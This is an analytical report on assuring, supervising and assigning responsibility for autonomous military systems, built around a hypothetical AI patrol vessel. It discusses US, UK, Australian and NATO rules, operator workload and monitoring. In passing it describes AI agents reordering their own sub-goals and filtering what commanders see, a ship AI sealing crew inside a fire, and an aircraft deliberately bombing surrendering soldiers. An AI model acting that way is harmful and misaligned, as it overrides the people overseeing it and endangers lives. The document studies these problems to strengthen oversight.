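Even an attentive operator needs time to take control. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control of an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. At 10 metres per second, the patrol vessel travels 260 metres in 26 seconds, and its operator may have to work out what the vessel is doing before taking over.

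The number of vessels per operator matters at least as much. If an operator watches three vessels in turn for 20 seconds each, every vessel goes unwatched for 40 seconds at a time and can travel 400 metres. With twelve vessels, those figures rise to 220 seconds and 2.2 kilometres. The commander sets this ratio, often because of staff shortages, and can reduce supervision to a formality without any change to the software.

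Researchers are developing ways to measure the limit. In the experiment in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), people watch a seven-second clip of drones in four colours and try to name the colour of the drone that vanishes. *FleetScape* (2026) tested an interface for supervising fleets of different sizes, with six expert pilots in its main study. A service could use similar tasks to set a maximum number of vessels per operator, but it would also have to test whether operators notice when a vessel chooses a strange goal, which is harder to see than a missing drone.

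Airport security has a useful method for checking this on real shifts. Screening software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. A navy could occasionally show the patrol vessel's operator a false change of task, without affecting the real vessel, and time the response. Commanders would then know how well this crew supervises in the fourth hour of a shift, which they could not learn from any earlier test.

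### Before launch or throughout the mission?

Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant human control is a poor basis for military operations because it depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam, and it slows the machine to the speed of its supervisor. They think human judgement comes mainly through the commander's intent and the limits set before the machine leaves. They also note that people remain responsible, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the launch.

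Davidovic challenges this view. She argues that language-model agents that combine battlefield data or manage a battle take over two tasks that commanders used to do, interpreting the order and deciding what to do next. An agent told to maintain control of an area of sky might create its own sub-goals and reorder them when a new radar track appears. The commander would have approved the order without considering the sub-goals. Judgement before launch also suffers if an agent has already decided which information the commander sees. She concludes that some of these agents are incompatible with human judgement in lethal operations, though she acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted them.

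Her objection applies less strongly to the patrol vessel, because the commander can read its complete list of goals. But the commander can't judge before launch whether a call that arrives at 14:00 will be genuine. By enabling the rescue task, the commander accepts the vessel's error rate for such calls in advance. The commander exercises real judgement in doing so only if he or she knows the rate and has reason to think it applies in these waters.

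Judgement before launch also goes out of date. If each hour brings a 2% chance that something invalidates the orders, such as a fishing fleet moving in, the chance is 11% over a six-hour mission and 62% over a two-day one. A time limit is one of the commander's best tools when the link is unreliable, because it brings the vessel back for a fresh decision. For a short survey in quiet waters, judgement before launch may be enough. Where the important facts appear only during the mission and a mistake could kill someone, the commander should keep a person involved or leave that task switched off.

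### The new command's part in training

The Autonomous Warfare Command may eventually shape how American forces prepare for these decisions. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, promising "service-like authorities" and new military occupations in each department so that people could build careers in operating autonomous systems (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The day after Hegseth's announcement, the Army ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

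A memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, called for the services to receive instructions on robotics career fields by 4 December and for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027. The new autonomous command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. It still needs legislation, although the memo says the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The start-up money depends on a budget bill that may not pass, according to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

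Career fields could help a great deal, since an operator who spends years with such vessels will learn habits that no short course can teach. But the approved mission statement in the memo covers building and sustaining unmanned forces quickly and cheaply, and doesn't mention certifying operators or telling commanders what a system can't do. The team setting up the command plans to measure success by how fast it fields solutions to battlefield problems, although its leaders also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision" (*Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026)).

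The Directive already requires the head of US Special Operations Command, along with the services, to certify operators' training. An update could explicitly give the new Autonomous Warfare Command the same duty. The command would then need some separation between the people who certify operators and those responsible for speed. Hegseth wants it to "fuse procurement with operations", so a late certificate would count against the same organisation that had bought the vessel.

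## Who must assure the system again when it or its surroundings change?

An operator's certificate and a commander's one-page summary both describe the version of the patrol vessel that testers examined, but the vessel may soon change. Fixing a bug changes the code. Retraining the distress estimator on more night calls may also change its answers to daytime calls that it used to get right. An enemy can make the test results out of date without touching the vessel, by sending a kind of fake call that testers never tried.

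Learning in service causes the most trouble, because the software changes without anyone issuing a new version. If each of 25 vessels adjusted its distress estimates to the calls it heard, the navy would soon have 25 different estimators, and a test of one would no longer be good evidence about the rest. The Department of Defense's manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) does not forbid this, but it requires test plans to state when, how and how often a model trains. A navy could keep most of the benefit by having its vessels only record data at sea, then retraining one model ashore and testing it before sending it to the whole fleet.

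### Checks after each update

Once the vessel carries a weapon, section 3 of Directive 3000.09 applies. The Department of Defense requires appropriate tests of any change made after the first round of operational tests, to ensure that the change has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must use simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible.

An update can weaken a safety feature without altering its code, so a review of that code would find nothing wrong. The patrol vessel's run-time monitor hands control to the simple controller 335 metres from a stationary ship, allowing two seconds for the next check and the engines' response. If a larger distress estimator slows the onboard computer and stretches those two seconds to three, the vessel travels 10 metres further before it starts to slow, and may stop 190 metres from the other ship instead of 200.

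The tests must also identify any new "operating state", which the Directive defines as a variable or vector reflecting the system's status. Each new or revised state needs tests tailored to it. The Directive also refers to a state transition matrix, which describes how the system can move between states. If an update changes the matrix, the whole system may need follow-on operational tests, as DOT&E directs.

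### Adding a fourth goal

Suppose a software update lets the vessel shadow suspected smugglers, a task its designers did not originally provide for. If each task counts as one operating state, the matrix looks like this:

| From | To survey | To investigate | To rescue | To shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Same task | Tested | Tested | New |
| Investigate | Tested | Same task | Tested | New |
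| Rescue | Tested | Tested | Same task | New |
| Shadow | New | New | New | New task |

Adding a fourth task raises the number of possible switches between tasks from six to twelve, so testers have six new switches and the new task to examine. At 299 clean runs each, these need 2,093 runs, or nearly three years at two runs a day. Engineers can reduce that number by forbidding some switches. For example, if the checker never lets the vessel leave a rescue to follow a smuggler, testers only need evidence that the checker blocks that switch.

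The old test results may not hold either. Suppose engineers value shadowing a smuggler at 30, between the survey's 10 and the rescue's 40. A distress call with an estimate of 0.5 gives the rescue a score of 20, which used to beat the survey. But if the software also estimates a 70% chance that a passing boat belongs to smugglers, shadowing scores 21 and the vessel follows the boat. It ignores a call that it would have answered the day before, although nobody changed the rescue software. For machines that rank their own goals, this is a good argument for replacing the Directive's "may" with "must".

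Retesting every task and switch to the same standard would take 4,784 runs, so testers need a way to narrow down what they retest. The manual suggests differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar programs. Testers could run the old and new software on 10,000 recorded situations. If the two versions chose different tasks in 150 of them, people could judge which choice was better in each. The recordings would probably contain few smugglers, though, so the new task would still need fresh tests.

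Whether the update changes the matrix also depends on how the service defines a state. If it recognises only "working", "returning" and "stopped", shadowing smugglers counts as "working" and the matrix stays the same. In the developer's 36-state model, which also includes fuel, the radio link and the type of contact, the fourth task would raise the number of states to 48. The Directive allows either definition, but for a machine that picks its own tasks, the current task should always be part of the state.

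### Who watches, and who can switch it off?

The service that owns the weapon must coordinate with DOT&E and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to provide for monitoring that reveals when a change in the design or surroundings calls for more tests. DOT&E sets the standards for collecting data after fielding and for how programmes monitor their systems. Under the manual, the programme manager writes the criteria that trigger new operational tests.

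The programme manager decides in advance which results would be bad enough to disrupt the programme. A trigger such as "significant degradation" would be easy to argue away. A better one would specify a number and an action. For example, if a vessel's movements fail to match its log four times in 100 changes of task, the fleet stops changing tasks until the Navy's test agency has investigated. If the true failure rate were one in 100, chance would set off this trigger in only about 2% of sets of 100 changes.

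The Pentagon's chief AI officer must also monitor AI in autonomous weapons, but that office has fallen behind on related work. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April 2026.

Several people can limit the damage when something goes wrong. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off, and a commander can withdraw a task. Test organisations must support tools that raise an alert, disengage the system, or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version restores software that testers have examined, but conditions may have changed since they examined it. If the navy updated the estimator because of a new fake, the old version will still treat that fake as real.

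The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially modify an AI system that forces depend on. This prevents a supplier from shutting down a fleet during a dispute. But a developer who discovers a dangerous fault outside working hours must still find an official who can approve the fix, so the contract should name that official and a deputy.

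The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could make ownership less clear. The Directive gives the monitoring duty to the services, US Special Operations Command and the defence agencies, but not to other combatant commands. The command's planners are due to confer with Congress by 31 December 2026 about acquisition and "service-like" authorities, according to Vincent. If the command owns vessels, it should also have the duty to monitor them.

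### Detecting drift

The manual requires test organisations to enable "timely detection of data drift", a change over time in the data a system receives, but it sets no method or threshold. One standard method, the chi-squared test, compares recent data with what engineers would expect from the original tests.

Suppose 60% of the distress calls in the tests had estimates below 0.2, 20% had estimates from 0.2 to 0.3, and 20% had higher ones. The fleet's 25 vessels each hear two calls a week, so they collect 200 in four weeks:

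| Distress estimate | Expected calls | Actual calls | Difference squared, divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 120 | 96 | 4.8 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 40 | 44 | 0.4 |
| Above 0.3 | 40 | 60 | 10.0 |

The last column adds up to 15.2. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a total above 6 about 1 time in 20, but a total above 15.2 only about 1 time in 2,000. Something has probably changed, though the test cannot show whether the cause is a stormy month, an enemy or a faulty radio.

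A single vessel would take ten weeks to hear 20 calls, and the same proportions would give a total of only 1.5. Chance alone would produce a larger total almost half the time. Pooling the fleet's data therefore reveals a change that affects every vessel much sooner, but it can hide a change that affects only one.

The navy also has to limit false alarms. If it checks ten such measures every four weeks and investigates every result that would occur by chance only one time in 20, it will get six or seven false alarms a year, and staff may start to ignore alarms. With a threshold of one in 1,000, it would get about one false alarm every eight years, and the total of 15.2 would still count as an alarm.

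Fakes that sound exactly like genuine calls may not change these proportions, so the navy also needs to record what its vessels find. In peacetime, 40% of calls rated at 0.4 are genuine. If the fleet answers 20 of them, the chance of finding three or fewer ships in distress is under 2%, so a result that low suggests the genuine share has fallen. But if an enemy's fakes have cut that share to 20%, the fleet will get such a result only about 41% of the time. The fleet also learns nothing about the calls it ignores unless a coastguard or another ship reports what happened.

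### When must senior officials approve it again?

A modified version of a weapon that has passed the senior review needs new approval at both stages if it differs substantially from what the officials approved. The Directive counts changes to the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, and to the countermeasures expected from an enemy, but it does not define "substantially".

If officials had approved a version of the patrol vessel to attack enemy boats on its own, correcting its fuel gauge would not require a new review. Moving it from quiet coastal waters to a crowded strait, or installing a new model that identifies targets differently, probably would. The smuggler task would change its missions, even if the navy forbade it to fire at smugglers. A service might argue that this change was too small to count, and the service decides what to submit.

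Small changes can also add up. Ten updates might each take one percentage point off the confidence the software must have before it attacks, lowering it from 95% to 85%, and each could pass as routine tuning. The Directive compares a modified weapon with the one that officials approved, so the service should compare every update with that version and not with the previous one.

The rule refers to modified versions and variants, so it is less clear about a weapon that stays the same while the enemy changes. If the enemy used new decoys, an unmodified weapon might need more tests, but it would not obviously need a new senior review. The three-year limit in the Coons-Reed bill would eventually bring such a weapon back to the officials.

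### Updates in days

The Pentagon wants software to change much faster than its traditional test campaigns allow. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) describes software as "never done" and tests as "continuous activities, not final gates". The instruction has been in force since 8 September and applies to nearly all the department's software outside early research and prototyping, including software on unarmed vessels.

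Under the instruction, automated tests give developers, users and testers feedback on every code change. Operational testers must observe development. They must also accept validated automated results and data from real use if this evidence is realistic enough. An overnight simulation of the patrol vessel could therefore support an operational evaluation. Developmental and operational testers may share data but must evaluate it separately.

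The procedures also require a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and developers remain accountable for those changes (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Suppose an AI coding tool raises the survey's value from 10 to 12, so that the patrol vessel ignores some calls it used to answer. A person would have to approve that change only if the service had classed the task values as safety-critical. The service should class them that way.

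For each AI capability, the service must set measurable benchmarks, meet them before deployment and monitor them continuously in operation. The Department of War also requires a record of the AI models, versions and significant datasets that developers used to generate or test software. The record would help engineers find other code that might share a fault.

Some military software already changes at this pace. In the Navy's Project AMMO, the Defense Innovation Unit and its contractors cut the time to retrain mine-recognition models for underwater drones from about six months to days. Updates to those models are easier to test than a new set of goals because the models recognise objects and do not choose tasks.

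### Is a quick fix worth the loss of tested status?

Delay can also be dangerous. The Defense Innovation Board (2019), which advised the Pentagon on technology, argued that slow software development put troops at unacceptable risk by denying them tools they needed. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that Russia learns from every engagement of its autonomous drones, and that the United States cannot match that pace by deliberating. It recommends experiments in training exercises and systematic analysis after each mission.

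The contest over fake distress calls shows how much the speed of fixes can matter. If each fix takes 21 days, an enemy who finds a new fake in 4 days has a working one 84% of the time. Adding a ten-week test campaign to every fix would raise this to 96%. Finishing each fix in three days, including tests, would lower it to 43%.

Frequent updates also create more chances to introduce a fault. If the navy updates the vessel every week and each update has a 1 in 100 chance of introducing a serious fault that the quick tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is about 41%, and an enemy might find that fault before the navy does.

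The navy can often avoid choosing between a known fault and an untested fix by turning off the affected task. Without the rescue task, the vessel can still survey and investigate, and testers have already examined how it switches between those two tasks in both directions. Turning off rescue would be a poor permanent solution because the vessel would not respond to people who needed help, but it would give testers time to test the fix.

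The time needed for testing should depend on the change. A fix that only improves the distress estimator could go to sea after a night of simulation, a replay of old calls and a few live runs. A new goal or a new set of task values should wait for a full test campaign, because it can alter choices throughout the system. Even a quick fix could go to five of the 25 vessels first, so that an enemy who found a fault in it could not divert the whole fleet with the same call.

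## How do Britain, Australia and NATO divide the work?

Anyone who sends five vessels to sea with a quick fix accepts a risk on behalf of the people those vessels will meet. Under American rules, which official accepts that risk depends mainly on the hazard's rating. British rules assign the risk to a named person, often a commander, who must reduce it as far as is reasonable and pass it to someone more senior if it is still too high to accept.

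### A name for each risk to life

The British practice grew out of the loss of a Nimrod aircraft in 2006. In his report, Haddon-Cave criticised the aircraft's safety case and found that years of cuts and reorganisation had spread responsibility for airworthiness so thinly that it was hard to say who held it. The armed forces then made particular commanders "duty holders", who answer personally for the risk to life from activities they control.

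*S&EP Leaflet 09 2015* (2024), from DE&S, the organisation that buys most British military equipment, sets out three tiers of duty holder: senior, operating and delivery, with the delivery duty holder closest to the activity. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026) requires commanders and managers to refer any risk greater than they are authorised to accept to someone more senior. The ministry's *JSP 815 Annex E* (2026) requires delegation letters for activities with duty holders, so a document should show who held a given risk on a given day.

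Only some dangerous activities have a duty holder. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 5 Supervision contracting and control activities*, one reason to appoint one is that an activity carries a credible risk to life that ordinary safety arrangements don't control well enough, but the organisation's most senior leader considers the activity justified. The patrol vessel could ram a fishing boat, so the Royal Navy might well decide that the vessel needs a duty holder. The UK Ministry of Defence (2026) reserves the title "executive duty holder" for a person formally appointed for a particular activity, so seniority alone doesn't make someone a duty holder.

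Duty holders must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British safety law means taking every further precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the harm it would prevent. Suppose the run-time monitor cuts the chance that a patrol vessel kills someone in a collision during its service life from 0.5% to 0.025%. If the Navy values preventing a death at £2 million, the monitor's benefit is 0.00475 × £2 million, or £9,500 per vessel. If the Navy treats a cost above three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, it must fit the monitor at any price up to £28,500 per vessel. Unlike the American risk matrix, which sets who may accept a risk of a given size, this test determines whether the duty holder must reduce the risk further before anyone accepts it.

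### "Safe to operate" and "operate safely"

British naval practice requires equipment to be "safe to operate" and people to "operate safely". *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper by a Royal Navy weapon engineer and researchers at Cranfield University, compares this division with driving, where the car needs a roadworthiness certificate and the driver needs a licence. For a ship, equipment authorities defend a safety case and obtain certification from the Naval Authority. Training authorities prepare the crew, and the commanding officer ensures that they follow their training and the law. According to DE&S's *SEP Leaflet 17 2023* (2025), regulations use different titles for the person accountable for "operate safely", including all three tiers of duty holder.

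The patrol vessel's software does part of the crew's job, so it doesn't fit neatly under either equipment approval or crew training. Training authorities know how to examine sailors but not training data, and equipment authorities can't assess a learned model with their usual software certificates. Spayne and colleagues therefore propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely". A system would first receive interim accreditation for a particular environment, then full accreditation after a long record of safe performance. It could lose that accreditation at any time. The vessel's hull and engines would still need equipment approval, and the people who maintain it or take control in an emergency would still need training.

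In one of their examples, a ship's AI seals a burning compartment with engineers inside because it calculates that they can neither put out the fire nor escape before it spreads to a fuel leak. Testing the valves would show only that they close. The navy would also need evidence about when the software would sacrifice part of the crew, and somebody would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

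The researchers interviewed 20 people from the Ministry of Defence and industry. Most confused automation with autonomy, even though they knew systems such as the Phalanx gun in detail. They agreed that people should be able to turn a machine's autonomy up and down. The researchers also learned that some developers of autonomous ships and cars had left out manual controls, then had to add them later or abandon trials.

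These accounts are useful, but they can't show that the third category would catch an unsafe machine. When Spayne and colleagues published their model, they were still validating it through further interviews with duty holders, commanding officers, developers and others. Interviews can establish whether such people would accept the model, but a trial on a real system would be better evidence that it works.

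The proposal also doesn't specify how long a system's record must be for full accreditation. If the patrol vessel changed task 200 times in service without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1.5%, and the count might have to restart after a software update.

Spayne and colleagues concluded in 2024 that buying systems meant to be autonomous most of the time was "unviable", largely because assurance would cost far more than for manual or automated equipment. They give no cost figures, so their conclusion is better read as a warning than a measurement. But they sensibly suggest that buyers first ask whether a system needs autonomy. For example, a navy that only needs to survey the seabed could buy a vessel that never changes its own task.

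British naval rules are also hard to apply to a vessel like this in an emergency. They let a commanding officer break a safety rule without asking first and answer for it afterwards, so a captain could cross the patrol boundary to save the crew of the drifting fishing boat. But the patrol vessel has no captain aboard, and nobody can reach it once the radio link fails. A duty holder would have to authorise the crossing in advance or accept that the vessel may leave people adrift.

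### JSP 936 and the choice of task

The UK Ministry of Defence sets separate rules for AI in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. The rules cover software that allocates tasks. They also cover the unarmed patrol vessel, which Directive 3000.09 excludes, and reinforcement learning in autonomous systems, which the American manual on operational tests leaves out. Like the American rules, JSP 936 assumes that people provide the high-level goals.

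Every major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that its AI projects are suitably assured. The organisation's board must send an annual statement of ethical assurance, with auditable evidence, to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. Large or ethically risky projects should also have an ethics manager and some form of independent ethics assurance.

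Each use of AI gets one of five ethical risk ratings, from minor to critical, based on impact and likelihood. Minor and moderate risks stay with the organisation that runs the project. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves large investments. Critical risks go to the second permanent under secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. AI that applies force or has a novel or contentious use merits "special attention".

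The rating measures the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended, so a developer who promises a good run-time monitor can lower the rank required to approve the vessel. I would want the approving official to also see what the rating would be without the monitor.

JSP 936 requires much of the evidence a good assurance case would contain. The project must define the operating envelope, test the AI across it and at its edges, and show that the AI behaves safely outside it. A separate team must have its own data to check the model. After retraining, testers must check old abilities as well as new ones. If the doubts about assurance are too great, the ministry must not use AI for that purpose.

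Where AI replaces people, the project team may be able to argue that the AI creates no more risk than those people did. For the patrol vessel, whether this argument holds depends on what the vessel is compared with. A vessel that misses 10% of genuine distress calls is worse than a crew that misses 5%, but better than no ship at all. The team should state in the assurance case which comparison it uses.

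The contract rules are less strict. Officials must require suppliers to demonstrate their competence, but the rules only recommend that officials consider access to data and algorithms when drawing up contracts. If a supplier can't provide enough evidence, the ministry's own team may have to produce it, which would be difficult without the training data.

### How well do the rules work?

When the UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, it called the rules an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that 17 organisations had nominated responsible AI officers by October 2025. Their biggest problem was a shortage of qualified people. They also reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms, and were still turning the policy into guidance for particular uses.

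This account draws on the organisations' statements about themselves and doesn't give the number of projects that met or missed the requirements. The American auditors did count the projects with no matching requirements. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, an outside view, argues that Britain's buying system was never designed for technology that can change its behaviour after delivery and depends on rights to data and models.

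Under JSP 936, when AI moves from development to operational use, the receiving organisation's responsible AI officer must "understand and accept the risk" of using it. But the UK Ministry of Defence also describes these officers as facilitators who do not test or certify systems and are not responsible for assuring them. The patrol vessel could then have a duty holder who accepts the risk to life and an AI officer who accepts the risk of using the software, each relying on the other to have examined how the software chooses tasks. Haddon-Cave's review partly concerned that kind of confusion, so the Navy should make one of them responsible, in writing, for the evidence on how the software chooses.

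Outsiders can't work out which rating the vessel would get. In February, SSRO (2026), the regulator of defence contracts awarded without competition, noted that Part 2 of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was still not public. *The UK's AI Principles*, a guide for project teams, mentions a five-question primer in Part 2 and a library of past projects with their ethical concerns and remedies. Suppliers can at least read the ministry's handbook for AI practitioners. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes the handbook's templates for documenting models and whole systems, and its map of what evidence each party should provide and when to refer a problem upwards.

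Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), is more cautious about learning in service. It recommends that early machine-learning models in aircraft systems stay fixed after training and operate only within a defined envelope. Applied to the patrol vessel, this advice would rule out 25 estimators that each learn from different calls at sea.

### Who would sign for the patrol vessel?

Before a British system enters service and has a duty holder, its senior responsible owner, the official who answers for the whole programme, is accountable for risk to life, according to DE&S's *S&EP Leaflet 17 2023* (2024). Responsibility then passes to the people who use it. The main signatures in the two countries would be:

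| Decision | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk to life in trials | Senior responsible owner | An acquisition official whose rank depends on the risk |
| Accept the risk of a fatal collision in service | A duty holder, if the Navy appoints one | The acquisition executive, or a less senior acquisition official if a monitor lowers the risk; a users' representative must agree |
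| Let the unarmed vessel choose its tasks | The Navy or someone more senior, depending on the ethical risk rating | No separate approval |
| Let an armed version attack boats on its own | Whoever the rating requires, with special attention because the AI applies force | Three senior officials before development and three before fielding |

For the unarmed vessel, a US acquisition official accepts the collision risk and the users agree, whereas in Britain a commander on the users' side accepts it, relying on a safety case that the equipment side has prepared. The British commander has more reason to care about the result than the American official, because the vessel will operate under his or her command, but probably knows less about the software. Commanders tend to change jobs every few years, so a vessel that serves for 15 years may have half a dozen duty holders, and each needs to understand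 what the previous one accepted.

The American rule is clearer for the armed version because it publicly specifies which officials must approve the vessel and what they must check, while the British answer depends on a rating that outsiders can't calculate. But the British rules require a review of the vessel's choice of task even when it is unarmed.

### Australia's layers of control

In a paper for United Nations talks in 2019, Australia described a "system of control" in which people control a weapon through many layers, not only when it fires. The layers include legal review, design, testing, operator training, targeting rules, and post-mission assessment.

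Several layers of checks can be much safer than one if they fail independently. If six independent checks each missed one dangerous fault in five, together they would miss one in 15,625. But if all six relied on the same test report, and the testers had never tried a faked distress call, all six could miss a weakness to fakes. The paper's approach therefore depends on different people collecting some of their own evidence.

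Australia has also produced a more practical guide for contractors, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021). Kate Devitt and colleagues at the country's defence science agency and elsewhere developed it from a workshop of more than 100 people. The guide groups ethical issues under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability, and offers three tools. Developers use a checklist to explain the military setting, the decisions the AI supports and how it works with people. A risk matrix lists each ethical issue, the action needed and who must take it. For riskier projects, the contractor also writes a legal and ethical assurance plan.

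For the patrol vessel, one row of the matrix might read "abandons a damaged boat at the patrol boundary", with a named engineer and a deadline. A buyer could check whether the company had done this work more easily than whether it had kept a general promise to behave ethically. Devitt and colleagues presented the method as the workshop's findings, not as defence policy, so a contractor has to follow it only if the contract requires it. Australia's government-wide AI policy of September 2024 did not fill this gap because it excluded the defence portfolio.

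### NATO's common principles

NATO's members decide for themselves whether to field a weapon, so the alliance influences assurance mostly through shared principles and standards. In 2021, the members agreed on six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The patrol vessel would have trouble meeting this principle whenever it lost its radio link, unless it could detect its own faults and stop.

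These principles are too broad for testers to use as pass/fail criteria. In early 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which it planned to finish that year. The board was still developing the standard in November 2024, according to JSP 936. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 also called for a shared network for testing AI.

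A common certificate could save much repeated work. Under JSP 936, British officials must satisfy themselves that AI from another country meets British policy before they use it. If ten allies each built one system and checked the other nine, they would carry out 90 checks. If all ten trusted a common certificate, they would need only ten checks, one for each system. Each country would still have to test foreign systems in its own waters and against its own likely enemies.

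### Legal review before use

Britain and Australia also have a treaty duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. In Britain, military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the Ministry of Defence's think tank, conduct the reviews.

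The lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a lawful target. If the machine rather than a soldier distinguishes fighters from civilians, the lawyers also need its error rates, the test conditions, the limits on where it can go and evidence that those limits work. Sales material doesn't provide this information, so the developer and testers have to be involved early.

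Goal selection makes the evidence harder to interpret because it can take a weapon away from the setting that the lawyers considered. Suppose an armed patrol vessel recognises 95% of enemy boats but mistakes 1% of fishing boats for them:

| Where it goes | Enemy boats | Fishing boats | Enemy boats attacked | Fishing boats attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches to an enemy base | 20 | 80 | 19 | 0.8 |
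| Fishing ground | 2 | 500 | 1.9 | 5 |

Near the base, about 4% of its attacks hit fishing boats. If it answers a distress call from the fishing ground with its weapon still active, about 72% of its attacks hit them, even though the gun and recognition software are the same. Lawyers who reviewed only the approaches to the base would have missed this. The lawyers could approve the weapon on condition that it switches off outside the waters they reviewed, and engineers could build that condition into the checker or the run-time monitor.

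The original unarmed vessel is harder to classify. Software that redirects it from a survey to a rescue isn't a weapon, and a navy could reasonably decide that Article 36 doesn't apply. If the vessel also located targets for a missile battery, lawyers would have a stronger case for treating the whole arrangement as a means of warfare. JSP 936 reduces this uncertainty by requiring legal advice at the start of every AI project and again at any relevant later stage.

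### What states agreed in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The treaty restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and only afterwards will the parties decide whether it should be legally binding.

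The convention's 128 parties make decisions by consensus, so a few can block a treaty that most want. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately.

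Article 36 requires the lawyers who review weapons to apply every rule of international law that binds their state, so a protocol that Britain or Australia joined would add to what developers and testers must prove. A voluntary text would add no such requirement, although either government could adopt it as policy. The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets, so even a binding protocol would probably leave the unarmed patrol vessel's choice of task to national rules.

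## When such a system fails, who can be held responsible?

Before a machine goes to sea, an American acquisition executive signs to accept a rated risk, or a British duty holder signs to answer for a risk to life. Those signatures help investigators after a death, but they don't settle whether the signer deserves blame or who has to pay. Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be blamed if the machine is autonomous enough.

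### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias made the original argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally blame a machine's maker or operator for what it does because the maker or operator could have predicted it. Neither can predict what a machine that keeps learning will do, so neither can fairly be blamed. Matthias thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, and concluded that society faced a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

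The philosopher Robert Sparrow (not the Sparrow who wrote about testing with Tate) later applied the argument to war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an armed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Nothing has malfunctioned, and a human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The argument has four premises:

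1. In a just war, someone must normally be able to answer for each death. Combatants owe this to their enemies as a matter of respect, and without it nobody could prosecute war crimes.
2. The designers can't answer for the bombing unless they were negligent. If they disclosed that the machine might attack the wrong target, whoever sent it into battle accepted that risk. A machine that learns may also make choices that its designers neither controlled nor foresaw, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
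3. The commander can't answer for it either, once the machine really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders no longer determine what it does.
4. The machine can't, because holding it responsible would mean punishing it, and only something that can suffer can receive punishment.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares them with child soldiers, who are independent enough that the adults who send them don't control them, but too immature to be fully responsible.

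For the patrol vessel, the third premise is the weakest. Sparrow accepts that a commander who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, and he thought that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still similar to artillery. The patrol vessel is similar too, because people wrote its list of tasks and set the values used to choose between them. A commander who enables the rescue task can't know which calls the vessel will misjudge, but can know that three in four will be false at an estimate of 0.25. To be responsible for taking a risk, a person needs to know roughly how large it is, but doesn't need to know how each case will turn out.

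Sparrow finds this an odd way to treat "smart" weapons because it reduces their choices to a kind of inaccuracy. But the user of a smart weapon can still be responsible for its misses, even if it misses less often than a dumb one.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility. One officer might be responsible for the patrol vessel's boundaries and another for enabling its rescue task. This helps when somebody has neglected a duty, but if everyone did their job well and the vessel still killed someone, there would be no fault to divide.

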